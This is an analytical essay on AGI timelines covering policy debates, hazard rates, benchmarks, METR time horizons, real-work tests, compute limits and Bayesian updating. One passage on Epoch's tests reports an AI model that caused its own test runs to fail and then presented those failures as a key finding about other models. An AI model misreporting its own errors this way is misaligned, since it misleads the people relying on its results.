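In 2025 the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, criticised discussion of AGI for giving AI a "veneer of inevitability", since people assume that if one company doesn't achieve AGI, another will. The Institute argued that this gives governments an excuse to do nothing about the AI that already affects their citizens. It also argued that AGI becomes "the argument to end all other arguments", because its supporters can justify almost any expense or harm by what it will deliver later. Its example is Eric Schmidt, formerly Google's CEO, who dismissed AI's harm to the climate on the grounds that people aren't set up to cooperate on climate change anyway, which would make building more data centres the best hope for the climate.

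Similar complaints are much older than ChatGPT. Dotson (2015) described the antidemocratic slant of technological determinism as already well recognised among scholars, and examined how people come to believe that certain technologies are unavoidable.

Most of this concerns why people predict AGI and how the prediction affects politics, not whether it is true. People who profit from a prediction may still be right. The Institute does cite some evidence about the prediction itself, a survey of nearly 500 AI researchers, 76% of whom thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. But the survey is mainly evidence about the next few years, because researchers may find other approaches.

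The Institute's argument does bear on the truth of the prediction in one way, because AGI, unlike rain, depends on what people believe about it. If voters and officials think nobody can stop AGI, they won't try, and AGI becomes more likely. Suppose governments have a 20% chance of preventing AGI for good if they think they can, and a 2% chance if they think they can't. If AGI is otherwise certain, persuading them that they can't raises its long-run probability from 80% to 98%. Fisher and Severini also warn that calling AGI inevitable may help make it so.

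Predictions can also have the opposite effect. The Institute says that people who warn of extinction have done as much as anyone to speed up the industry, because they make AI look all-powerful and worth racing to build. But by late 2026 such warnings were leading employees and politicians to discuss limits. The Institute gives examples of one effect but measures neither, so it hasn't shown which is larger.

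Dafoe disagrees that predictions of AGI deprive people of agency. He thinks people who want to shape history need to understand accurately what will oppose them, so that they can put their effort where it will last. This is compatible with the Institute's best point. "Rival companies will build AGI unless governments stop all of them" includes both the pressure to build it and a possible remedy, whereas "AGI is inevitable" leaves out the remedy. Dafoe works for a company that is trying to build AGI, and the Institute opposes the direction such companies are taking.

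### Decisions under discussion in late 2026

By late 2026, people inside the leading companies were arguing about whether to keep training new models. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an article on the news site Axios based on more than two dozen sources, reported that many employees no longer believed anyone could safely release their companies' strongest internal models. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models entirely. OpenAI replied that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company, and that it had delayed work on a recent model to improve security.

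A company that keeps AGI for internal use has still built it. Its system would fulfil a prediction that someone will build AGI, but not the forecast of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, whose threshold requires a commercially available system. A company that chooses not to train such a model hasn't built AGI, but its competitors may carry on, so industry-wide limits matter more than any one company's restraint. OpenAI's chief scientist has proposed such limits, and Mills quotes Sam Altman calling the proposal the most important thing OpenAI had published in a while.

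The British government has asked for control of AI, which is a different thing from a halt. On 30 November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact" for countries to agree on while Britain holds the presidency of the G20 in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists its four guardrails:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
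- Developers are open about the risks and quick to report incidents.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing those risks.
- The public can be confident that AI is a force for good, built for science and medicine and out of the hands of bad actors.

A government could accept all four and still welcome AGI. But the requirement that people can step in may be stricter than it looks. Britain's AI Security Institute sees "significant limitations" in current safety methods and no reliable proof that they will work for more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). A government that enforced the requirement literally would have to forbid more powerful systems until that proof existed. Governments seldom interpret their promises so strictly, and the requirement is so far only a proposal.

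These discussions are evidence that the outcome is partly a choice, since some of the people closest to the work believe that they or their employers could stop. They are weaker evidence that anyone will stop, and employees told Axios they feared that executives would choose profits over safety. A reader might reasonably raise their estimate of the chance of a pause lasting some years, but the news gives little reason to change the estimate for a permanent halt.

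### A measure that changes the dates

US chip restrictions are already slowing some developers down. In November 2026 the Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' access to data centres abroad. American companies were also trying to stop them from using distillation, or training a model on the answers of a stronger one. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* describes both as attacks on methods that Chinese developers have long relied on. According to The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026), the pressure is delaying flagship models such as Z.AI's GLM-5.5. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that the Chinese company Moonshot, which usually leaves six months between major releases, expects to need 12 months or more if it loses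 its overseas computing entirely.

Suppose that Moonshot were ten major releases away from AGI. If each took six months, it would get there in five years, and if each took 12 months, it would get there in ten. Nobody knows the real number, but if only the gap between releases changes, Moonshot still gets there. The world's first AGI might not come any later, because the rule isn't meant to slow American companies. Chinese developers may also find ways around it. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) notes that distillation could undercut the curbs on chips. The curbs also give China a stronger reason to make better chips of its own. The delay would affect the long-run probability only if people used the extra years to agree on something more lasting.

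### When a delay becomes a permanent absence

The hazard rate, here the chance that people build AGI in a given decade if it doesn't yet exist, is a good way to tell a delay from a permanent absence. Assume that AGI is possible and that the hazard rate without restrictions is 20% per decade. The table shows the chance that AGI still doesn't exist after 50, 100 and 200 years in three cases: no restrictions, a complete worldwide halt that ends after 30 years, and restrictions that become more effective over time, so that the hazard rate starts at 20% but halves every decade.

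| Years from now | No restrictions | Halt for 30 years | Hazard halves every decade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 33% | 64% | 66% |
| 100 | 11% | 21% | 65% |
| 200 | 1% | 2% | 65% |

After 50 years, the temporary halt and the steadily tightening restrictions have been about equally effective at preventing AGI. After 200 years, AGI almost certainly exists if the halt was temporary, but probably doesn't exist, and never will, if the restrictions kept tightening. Keeping the chance of AGI being built low isn't enough to prevent it forever, because even at 1% per decade, AGI would more likely than not exist within about 700 years.

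For the hazard to keep falling towards zero, a halt would have to cover every country that could build AGI and survive wars and changes of government. It would also have to get stricter as computing got cheaper, because more people could afford to break it. If governments limited only the largest training projects, they would have to keep lowering the limit, perhaps until they were inspecting ordinary computers. They could ban faster chips instead, but that would seriously harm everyone who uses chips for something else. At least three more countries have built nuclear weapons since the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, one of the more successful attempts to restrain a technology, came into force in 1970.

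AGI could also stay unbuilt without a law against it, if a catastrophe ended advanced research or if people were content with narrower systems. Either situation could be temporary, because survivors might rebuild and a later generation might want more general systems.

The political measures now under discussion would therefore affect the short-run probability of AGI much more than the long-run one. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a worldwide halt begins soon and lasts at least ten years, and a 10% chance that such a halt, once begun, is permanent. If AGI would otherwise have a 40% chance of arriving within ten years, the possibility of a halt lowers that to 28%. If AGI would otherwise have a 90% chance of ever arriving, the possibility of a halt lowers that only to about 87%. Someone can accept these numbers and still want a halt, because a few extra decades to prepare may be worth having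 even if AGI eventually arrives.

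## Judging what is likely in the next few years

To judge whether AGI is more likely to arrive in 2029 or 2049, a forecaster needs to know how far present AI systems are from it, how fast they are improving, and whether they can keep improving at that speed. Facts about brains, physics and arms treaties are little help here. The relevant evidence comes from benchmark scores, the length of the tasks AI can finish, tests on real work, and the growth of the computing power, money and ideas that go into new systems. In late 2026, these sources gave very different impressions of how close AGI was.

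### Benchmark scores

A *benchmark* is a fixed set of problems, with a rule for scoring the answers, used to compare AI systems. Models now score nearly 100% on some of the hardest benchmarks. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in 2026, Latent Space, a publication for AI engineers, reported that the model scored 97.6% on the hardest version of FrontierMath, a collection of very difficult mathematics problems, and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games whose rules the player has to discover.

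A benchmark score near 100% shows that AI has mastered the kind of problem tested, but not how far its ability extends beyond it. Lower scores are also hard to interpret, because going from 40% to 50% may take a small adjustment or a major discovery, depending on which problems remain. Benchmarks can usually show which of two models is better at something, but seldom how much better, so nobody can predict when AGI will arrive simply by extending the trend in past scores.

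Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, avoids the ceiling by combining many benchmarks into one index. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports an overall score of 166 for Astra and 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Astra scored a record 170 in mathematics, but in software engineering it scored 164 to Fable's 167. Even a good index can therefore hide a weakness, which matters if the threshold requires every skill.

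Some benchmarks also measure speed. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of using a computer, at roughly 40 minutes per task, while an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 65.7% at roughly 75 minutes. Time and cost matter for some thresholds. For example, the threshold used by the Forecasting Research Institute's panel limits what AGI may cost to run.

In November 2026 an AI-assisted proof settled the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. It was the most striking mathematical result of the year. A company can train a model to do well on a particular benchmark, but nobody had an answer to this problem for a model to learn. The proof refutes the claim that AI could contribute nothing to mathematics at the highest level. It is harder to weigh as evidence about when AGI will arrive, because it is a single success in a field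 where people can check the result.

### METR's time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, introduced the *time horizon* in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). It is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, at which an AI succeeds half the time. This is easier to picture than a score, and forecasters rely on it heavily. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, the team that wrote *AI 2027* called it the best benchmark available for extrapolating to very capable AI.

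METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method:

1. METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity as quickly as they can. It averages the times of those who succeed.
2. An AI agent, which is a model with tools that let it act on a computer, attempts each task six times. Reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating.
3. METR fits a curve to the agent's chance of success on tasks of different lengths. For a task that takes a person time *t*, the chance is 1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)*ᵇ*), where *b* controls how sharply success falls as tasks get longer.
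4. When *t* equals *h*, this chance is one half, so *h* is the 50% time horizon.

If *h* is 40 hours and *b* is 1, the agent has an 80% chance of completing a 10-hour task and a 20% chance of completing a 160-hour one.

The time horizon measures tasks by how long they take people, not by how long an agent can work by itself. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. An agent's success rate on tasks at its horizon averages 50%, but its odds vary from task to task. OpenAI's GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR also doesn't count a thousand one-hour problems as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could divide them up and finish in an hour.

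*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements on 20 November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. It also reports that the length of task they can finish is doubling roughly every 3.6 months, which is about a tenfold increase each year. METR's first estimate was a doubling every seven months, or an increase of about 3.3 times a year.

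The speed of AI progress surprised even a forecaster who knew the data well. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year and gave about a 20% chance that it would exceed 40. The longest measured horizon was then about five hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), published less than two months later, says that her forecast already felt much too conservative, because METR had estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for a new model, Claude Opus 4.6. If a working week is 40 hours and the old and new tasks are comparable, progress in 2026 was near the top of the range she had thought likely.

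#### How far to trust the numbers

Any one model's horizon is very uncertain. For Opus 4.6, the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks long enough to test it properly. The task set that METR (2026) introduced in January had 31 tasks that would take a person eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of them and estimated the rest. In May it warned that any figure above 16 hours was unreliable with those tasks. Horizons also depend on choices in the analysis, and METR (2026) found that correcting one statistical mistake lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. The November update added much longer tasks, which should help with the shortage, though long tasks remain expensive to time.

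The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more reliable than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, repeated METR's calculation while allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. A systematic error in those times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which is about four months of progress at the current pace, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. It remains untested whether METR hired stronger people for the harder tasks. If it did, it would have underestimated how long those tasks take an ordinary professional, and the growth rate would also be wrong.

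Making a task ten times longer also does not always make it harder by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that each tenfold increase in length adds the same difficulty. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, and models whose horizons passed through that range would have appeared to improve faster than they really did. The best models passed that range long ago, but there could be another like it among tasks that take weeks or months, or a range where difficulty rises unusually fast.

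METR also warns against reading the horizon as a measure of how many jobs AI can do. Its tasks are self-contained, the instructions are clear, and a computer can usually score the result. The people it times are new to each project, like a recently hired contractor, so an experienced employee would finish sooner. AI also performed substantially worse when METR's researchers judged its work as a whole instead of running automatic checks.

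The November update included some tasks that require judgment. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an article in *MIT Technology Review*, reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its researchers considered none of the designs useful. But newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Both findings can be true only if a borderline design can still be useless. In another task, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish, so a forecaster has a precise growth rate for checkable work but hardly any measure of growth for the rest.

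### Tests on real work

Epoch AI tests models on tasks its staff regularly do, such as planning research projects and designing graphics. It grades the results against the standard it expects of employees, and a score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to AI. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes the October round, in which GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 did best, with an average of 65%.

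A score of 65% doesn't mean a model could do 65% of the job. Epoch would have rejected or revised all of this work if an employee had submitted it, and a person would first have had to find the mistakes. In one pilot experiment, Astra set the limit on answer length too low for the models it was testing, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models.

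Epoch published another round of tests in November. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models, and none met the employee standard on any task drawn from Epoch's own work. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two are roughly tied on Epoch's benchmark index. The models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. However, two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre.

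The result "none on any task" partly reflects how Epoch chooses the tasks. Epoch had removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and Epoch's staff now partly automate that step. If Epoch removes every task that models master, the test will always consist of tasks they fail. The number of tasks removed would then be a better sign of progress than the number passed.

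OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimates that in October, agents used in the company's own research completed 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, without help, up from 23% in March. The rate varied from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. The figures cover only tasks that people gave to agents, which complicates the comparison between March and October. The real improvement was larger than the figures suggest if researchers had begun to trust agents with harder work, and smaller if they had learned which tasks agents are good at.

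The technologist Ramez Naam thinks AI models' time horizons on real work discredit forecasts based on METR's trend. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), he used Epoch's index to estimate the 80% METR horizons of models that OpenAI and Google use internally. An 80% horizon is the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time. His estimates were 33 times as long as the horizon on OpenAI's real work and 41 times as long as the one on Google's, which implies real horizons of only about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. He also found that the horizon on OpenAI's real work had grown much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied.

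Naam's comparison is a strong argument against treating METR's horizon as the length of job that a company can safely give to AI, but it is less decisive about future progress. Some real tasks may be impossible as stated, as Naam acknowledges. If 15% were, an agent would have to complete 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. OpenAI's agents also complete 80% of 12-minute tasks and nearly half of tasks that take two to four hours, so many of their failures must have causes other than length, such as missing background knowledge or unclear instructions.

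### Why such different results can all be true

An AI system that helps prove a famous theorem can still fail to design a usable chart, partly because people can check a proof. If each attempt at a problem has an independent 1% chance of success, 500 attempts have a 99.3% chance of producing at least one success, and a reliable checker can discard the failures. This method doesn't work for writing a research plan if an expert needs several hours to judge each plan, or if experts disagree.

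The same difference affects training. In *reinforcement learning*, developers let a model attempt many problems and strengthen whatever led to good results. This works well in mathematics and programming because a computer can check the answers automatically. It is harder to apply where success is less well defined. Models therefore improve fastest at the work that is easiest to measure, which is also what most benchmarks test.

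Real jobs also require many steps to go right. An agent that is 99% reliable at each step has only a 37% chance of completing 100 steps without an error, unless it notices and corrects its mistakes. If one error makes the whole result unusable, the agent may do most of the work well and still fail.

A similar calculation helps to explain Google DeepMind's results. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026), the company reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Suppose programming takes 30% of the time needed to develop a model, and AI makes it ten times faster. The whole project would then take 73% as long, a speed-up of only about 1.4 times. The gain is smaller if people have to wait for experiments or correct AI's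 code.

According to The News International, senior Google DeepMind executive Koray Kavukcuoglu said in an interview published on 29 November that recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, was a major factor in the company's recent gains. This seems to contradict the October report, but both could be right. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, the company may need more and more help from AI just to keep improving at the same pace. He may also have had newer results in mind, and he had an interest in making the company's progress sound impressive.

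Companies may differ as well. According to Newsroom America, another METR study in November concluded that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic. That would be important evidence for short timelines, but METR published the study with heavy redactions. Naam complains that Anthropic made METR remove the most compelling evidence, so outsiders can't check how strong it is.

The most relevant result depends on the threshold being forecast. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is highly relevant to forecasting great discoveries in mathematics. Epoch's failed assignments matter more for forecasting AGI that can do virtually every cognitive task, because such a system would have to do well at even the kind of work it does worst.

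### From a trend to a date

The time horizon is popular with forecasters because they can extrapolate it. Suppose the threshold is a 50% horizon of one working year, or 2,000 hours, on the kinds of tasks METR uses. Starting from 40 hours in November 2026, the horizon has to grow by a factor of 50, which is about 5.6 doublings. At 3.6 months per doubling, that takes about 20 months, so AI reaches the threshold in July 2028.

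We now change only the doubling time. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) gives three slower rates from METR's earlier data.

| Doubling time | Period it comes from | AI reaches 2,000 hours in |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | Latest figure, November 2026 | July 2028 |
| 135 days | 2025, up to August | December 2028 |
| 185 days | 2024 | September 2029 |
| 210 days | Longer historical trend | February 2030 |

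The choice of rate moves the date by up to 19 months, although every rate in the table comes from the same organisation's measurements. An error in the starting point matters less. If the true horizon in November 2026 was 20 hours instead of 40, AI needs one more doubling, which delays the result by 3.6 months at the most recent rate and seven months at the slowest.

None of these dates is a forecast of AGI, because METR's tasks are mostly technical and unusually well defined. Naam's gap gives a rough idea of how much this could matter. If AI's horizon is now 33 times shorter on real work than on METR's tasks, reaching a given horizon on real work will take about five more doublings than reaching it on METR's tasks. Those doublings would take 18 months at the latest rate and nearly three years at the slowest. This assumes that both horizons grow equally fast, but Naam's evidence suggests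 that the real-work horizon is growing more slowly. The calculation also doesn't cover tasks, such as judging philosophical arguments, for which nobody has a trend to extrapolate.

### How long the inputs can keep growing

Extrapolating a trend also assumes that its causes will continue. AI has improved largely because companies have used more computing power and found ways to get more from it. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, December 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a result that costs $60 million in computing today would cost $10 million next year.

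Spending can't grow very fast for long. If a company spent $1 billion on training a model and tripled that every year, it would need $243 billion after five years and more than $6 trillion after eight, or about a fifth of the annual output of the United States. Investors would demand large revenues well before that. In the third quarter of 2026, OpenAI took in about $10 billion and had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, according to The Next Web, so it still needs outside funding to grow.

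Electricity is another constraint. Asianet Newsable reported in November 2026 that the International Energy Agency expects the world's data centres to double their electricity use by 2030, growing about 15% a year. The agency expects growth to be limited by delays in connecting data centres to the grid and by shortages of memory, chip packaging and power equipment. More efficient chips allow computing power to grow faster than electricity use, but probably not enough for computing power to multiply several times over every year.

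Better algorithms may matter more than these limits suggest. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated the recent growth in capabilities. He added that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ calculations. But he considers computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because researchers need it to test their ideas. A shortage of computing power could therefore slow algorithmic progress too.

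Some growth can happen only once. Until recently, companies used a small share of their computing power for reinforcement learning. Raising that share from 1% to 50% gives reinforcement learning fifty times as much computing power, even if the total stays the same, but no company can repeat the increase. *METR Time Horizons* predicted that growth in time horizons would slow for this reason in 2026 or 2027. METR's latest doubling time does not show a slowdown yet.

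#### Why the hazard rate could rise and then fall

The hazard rate is the chance that AGI arrives in the next year if it hasn't already. If inputs grow quickly now and slowly later, this rate could be high for some years and much lower afterwards. We can see why by combining computing power and algorithmic efficiency into one quantity, *effective computing power*. Nobody knows how much of it AGI requires. Suppose each of the next ten tenfold increases has an 8% chance of being the one that first makes AGI possible, and there is a 20% chance that AGI needs more than all ten or never becomes possible.

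Suppose also that effective computing power grows tenfold every year for six years, and after that only tenfold every five years.

| Year | Chance that AGI arrives in that year | Hazard rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% | 8% |
| 6 | 8% | 13% |
| 7 | 1.6% | 3% |
| 15 | 1.6% | 4% |

The hazard rate in the sixth year is 13%, which is the 8% chance that AGI arrives that year divided by the 60% chance that it hasn't arrived in the first five. The rate falls to 3% a year later. AGI has a 48% chance of arriving in the first six years and a 32% chance of arriving in the following twenty. Someone who holds this view and sees no AGI after six years should expect to wait longer than before, but has no reason to conclude that it will never come.

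This pattern depends on people doing most of the research. If AI could do most of it instead, it might keep improving algorithms after spending levelled off, and the hazard rate could stay high or keep rising. Reports about research automation at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic therefore matter a great deal to forecasts of short timelines. A new method that needed far less computing power would also break the pattern.

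### Whether present methods are enough

Some critics think that no amount of growth will turn present systems into AGI. Their main argument is about *continual learning*, the ability to keep acquiring knowledge and skills through experience. A company trains a language model by adjusting billions of numbers, called weights, and normally stops adjusting them before customers use the model. The model can still use information from a conversation or notes, but doing so doesn't change its weights. A new employee, by contrast, may be much better at a job after six months of doing it.

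The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues that training a system to imitate people, which is how language models begin, can't produce a continual learner. Readers of Astral Codex Ten discussed his argument when Scott Alexander published *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026) there. One reader agreed with Byrnes, saying that even a long conversation can't substitute for learning that changes the weights. Byrnes also believes that later stages of training can't turn a language model into a real continual learner, but a passage this reader quoted shows that his argument doesn't include that claim.

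Another common objection concerns *hyperpolation*, which means extending a pattern in a new dimension rather than along a line already seen. Some of Alexander's readers think language models are systematically bad at this, and important discoveries often require it. Others replied that people find it difficult too, so the difficulty alone is little evidence against present methods.

Alexander's answer, as his readers summarise it, is that AI companies concentrate on enlarging their current systems because this still works. If it stopped working, they could all put their researchers and money into finding something else, and they would probably find a better method if one exists. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that the failure of language models would end progress towards AGI. It is less convincing as an argument that AGI will arrive soon, because nobody knows how long the search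 would take.

AI may not yet speed up the search for new training methods much. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI reported an experiment in which two models tried to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they hadn't seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 only 2%, despite thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. Newer models that already knew of the method did better but did not fully solve the task.

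Other readers of Alexander's essay doubted that continual learning is such a big obstacle. Companies now use reinforcement learning as well as imitation, and that training changes the model's weights. One reader suspected that companies freeze the weights afterwards mainly for practical reasons. A company that trains a new model every couple of months gains little from one that keeps learning, and each business customer would need its own copy, which would have to start learning again after an upgrade.

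Much depends on how quickly an AI system could learn. One reader imagined an agent that learned 100 times more slowly than a person. If a person needed 5 to 10 demonstrations of a task, the agent would need 500 to 1,000, and most employers would find it useless. A business with millions of similar customer conversations might still be able to train one, but a manager dealing with an unusual crisis would have too few examples.

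The importance of continual learning also depends on the threshold. The interviewer Dwarkesh Patel's threshold is AI that learns on the job as easily and quickly as a person in any white-collar work, and Forethought gives his median date for it as 2032. Some of Alexander's readers care more about whether AI can replace most office workers, and a system with frozen weights might do that if its makers trained it well enough in advance. But such a system might need people to guide it whenever it met a really new problem, and then it could not improve itself without them.

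The claim that "language models will not get there" concerns only one route to AGI. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that present methods are enough. If they are, the reader gives AGI a 60% chance of arriving within ten years and a 95% chance of arriving eventually. If they aren't, those chances fall to 20% and 85%, because researchers would first have to find another method. Overall, the reader gives AGI a 40% chance within ten years and a 90% chance in the long run. A conclusive argument that language models can't become AGI would halve the ten-year probability to 20%, but lower the long-run probability only to 85%.

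It would take a different argument to lower the long-run probability much further, for example that every practical method shares the same limitation.

### Ord's case for broad timelines

Toby Ord doesn't think anyone can settle these disputes well enough to name a narrow range of years. In his essay published by Forethought, he argues that people should hold *broad* timelines rather than short or long ones, spreading substantial probability over both near and distant years.

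Ord's first reason for broad timelines is that well-informed people from different fields, who know different things, disagree. Someone with a narrow timeline has to be very confident that most of the others are mistaken. His other reason is that many experts have broad timelines themselves, even when they are famous for a single date. In 2023 Daniel Kokotajlo, Ajeya Cotra and Ege Erdil each gave a distribution for when AI could replace people in 99% of the remote jobs of that time. Their medians were far apart, but the distributions overlapped a lot. Kokotajlo has since moved his forecast later, and Erdil has moved his earlier. Ord also cites Epoch's summary of leading estimates from 2023, in which every 80% interval was at least 50 years wide.

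Disagreement among experts is a good reason for humility, but it isn't enough to determine a timeline. Ten experts who rely on the same graph don't provide ten independent opinions, and some experts may have better evidence than others. Two people with broad timelines can also disagree about what to do now. Ord gives about a 20% chance of transformative AI within five years, whereas Kokotajlo's median for AI that matches top experts was about four years away when Ord wrote. Their thresholds differ somewhat, but governments might reasonably do more in response to Kokotajlo's forecast.

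Ord suspects that people sometimes argue because they describe different parts of the same probability distribution. One person says AI could transform the world in just a few years, and another says it will more likely take 10 or 20. Both are right on Ord's own distribution. He also warns against choosing the most convenient year within a broad range. A mayor who hears that a nearby volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year shouldn't plan as if it certainly won't. Waiting for certainty is no better, since it may come only once the event has already begun.

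Ord thinks the broad range of possible arrival dates for transformative AI also changes which projects are worth starting. He thinks a book takes about five years from planning to real influence, and he estimates about an 80% chance that transformative AI will still not exist by then. Writing a book can therefore make sense even for someone who takes the 20% chance of earlier arrival very seriously. Plans for later years also have to allow for a different world, since by 2035 other companies may lead the field and increasingly powerful AI may have pushed unemployment above 10%.

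Ord divides Kokotajlo's distribution by American presidential terms. It gives a 28% chance that AI at the level of top experts arrives during the current term, 35% during the next, 13% during the one after, and 24% later still. The chance of arrival in a given term, if it hasn't happened earlier, therefore rises from 28% to 49% in the next term and then falls to 35%. Kokotajlo thus expects this chance to peak soon, which would happen if rapid growth in inputs couldn't last. The next term is the most likely, but a government that prepared only for that term would have a 65% chance of preparing for the wrong one.

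## Updating the two probabilities separately

A year without AGI is evidence about both the short-run and the long-run probability, and it can raise one while lowering the other. Doubters often treat the whole history of AI research as a reason to lower both. Believers often reply that every year without AGI brings it a year closer. How far each side is right depends on what a person believed before the search for AGI began, and can be calculated by hand.

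### The letter in the desk

The problem is clearest in an example unrelated to AI. In *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search*, Falk, Lipson and Konold (1994) asked people to imagine looking for an important letter. An assistant puts such letters in the desk 80% of the time and somewhere else the other 20%. The desk has eight drawers, and a letter in the desk is equally likely to be in any of them. The searcher opens one drawer after another and finds nothing. How likely is it now that the letter is in the desk, and how likely is it that the letter is in the next drawer?

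The answer to the first question is a long-run probability, and the answer to the second is a short-run one. Let *n* be the number of drawers, *L*₀ the initial probability that the letter is in the desk, and *i* the number of drawers found empty. The derivation uses Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given evidence.

1. If the letter is in the desk, the chance that the first *i* drawers are all empty is (*n* − *i*)/*n*. If it is somewhere else, they are certain to be empty.
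2. The overall chance of *i* empty drawers is therefore *L*₀(*n* − *i*)/*n* + (1 − *L*₀), which simplifies to (*n* − *iL*₀)/*n*.
3. The long-run probability is the share of that total in which the letter is in the desk, or (*n* − *i*)*L*₀/(*n* − *iL*₀).
4. The *n* − *i* unopened drawers are all equally likely, so dividing by *n* − *i* gives the short-run probability, *L*₀/(*n* − *iL*₀).

With eight drawers and an initial probability of 0.8, the results are:

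| Empty drawers | Letter is in the desk | Letter is in the next drawer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4/5 (80%) | 1/10 (10%) |
| 1 | 7/9 (78%) | 1/9 (11%) |
| 4 | 2/3 (67%) | 1/6 (17%) |
| 7 | 1/3 (33%) | 1/3 (33%) |

One student found a way to see this without the formulas. An 80% chance spread over eight drawers is 10% each, so the remaining 20% is like two more hiding places outside the desk, making ten equally likely places in all. Each empty drawer removes one place and leaves the two outside the desk. After seven empty drawers, three places are left, and only one of them is a drawer.

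Failed searches lower the long-run probability unless the searcher was certain to begin with. In one of Arthur Conan Doyle's stories, Sherlock Holmes is certain that one of six plaster busts contains a pearl. With each bust he rules out, his chance of finding the pearl in the next one rises, until it reaches 100% for the last. Similarly, a forecaster who is certain that AGI will arrive by 2100 must stay certain as years pass without it, so each of those years makes each remaining year a more likely arrival date.

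### How people answer

Falk and colleagues gave 61 university and high-school students in Massachusetts this problem and an equivalent one about waiting at night for a bus that may have stopped running. Each student answered the long-run question for one story and the short-run question for the other. Thirty-five correctly answered that the long-run probability falls and 27 that the short-run probability rises, but only 12 got both directions right, and none got the numbers right.

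Two thirds of the answers came from keeping a probability fixed when it should have changed. Some students fixed the long-run probability. One wrote: "The probability that the letter is in the desk is 80%, and that's it!" That puts 80% on the last drawer after seven empty ones, when the right answer is 33%. Others fixed each drawer at 10%, which leaves only 10% for the whole desk after seven empty drawers. Falk and colleagues suspect that the students thought of the probability as a property of the desk, like its colour, when it describes what the searcher knows. Some had also learned in statistics classes that past coin tosses don't affect later ones, and they applied the lesson to drawers.

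Both mistakes have counterparts in arguments about AI. Someone who never lowers the long-run probability, and still expects AGI by a fixed date, has to fit the same probability into fewer and fewer years and will end up overconfident about the next few. Someone who subtracts a fixed amount from the long-run probability for every decade without AGI will give up too early.

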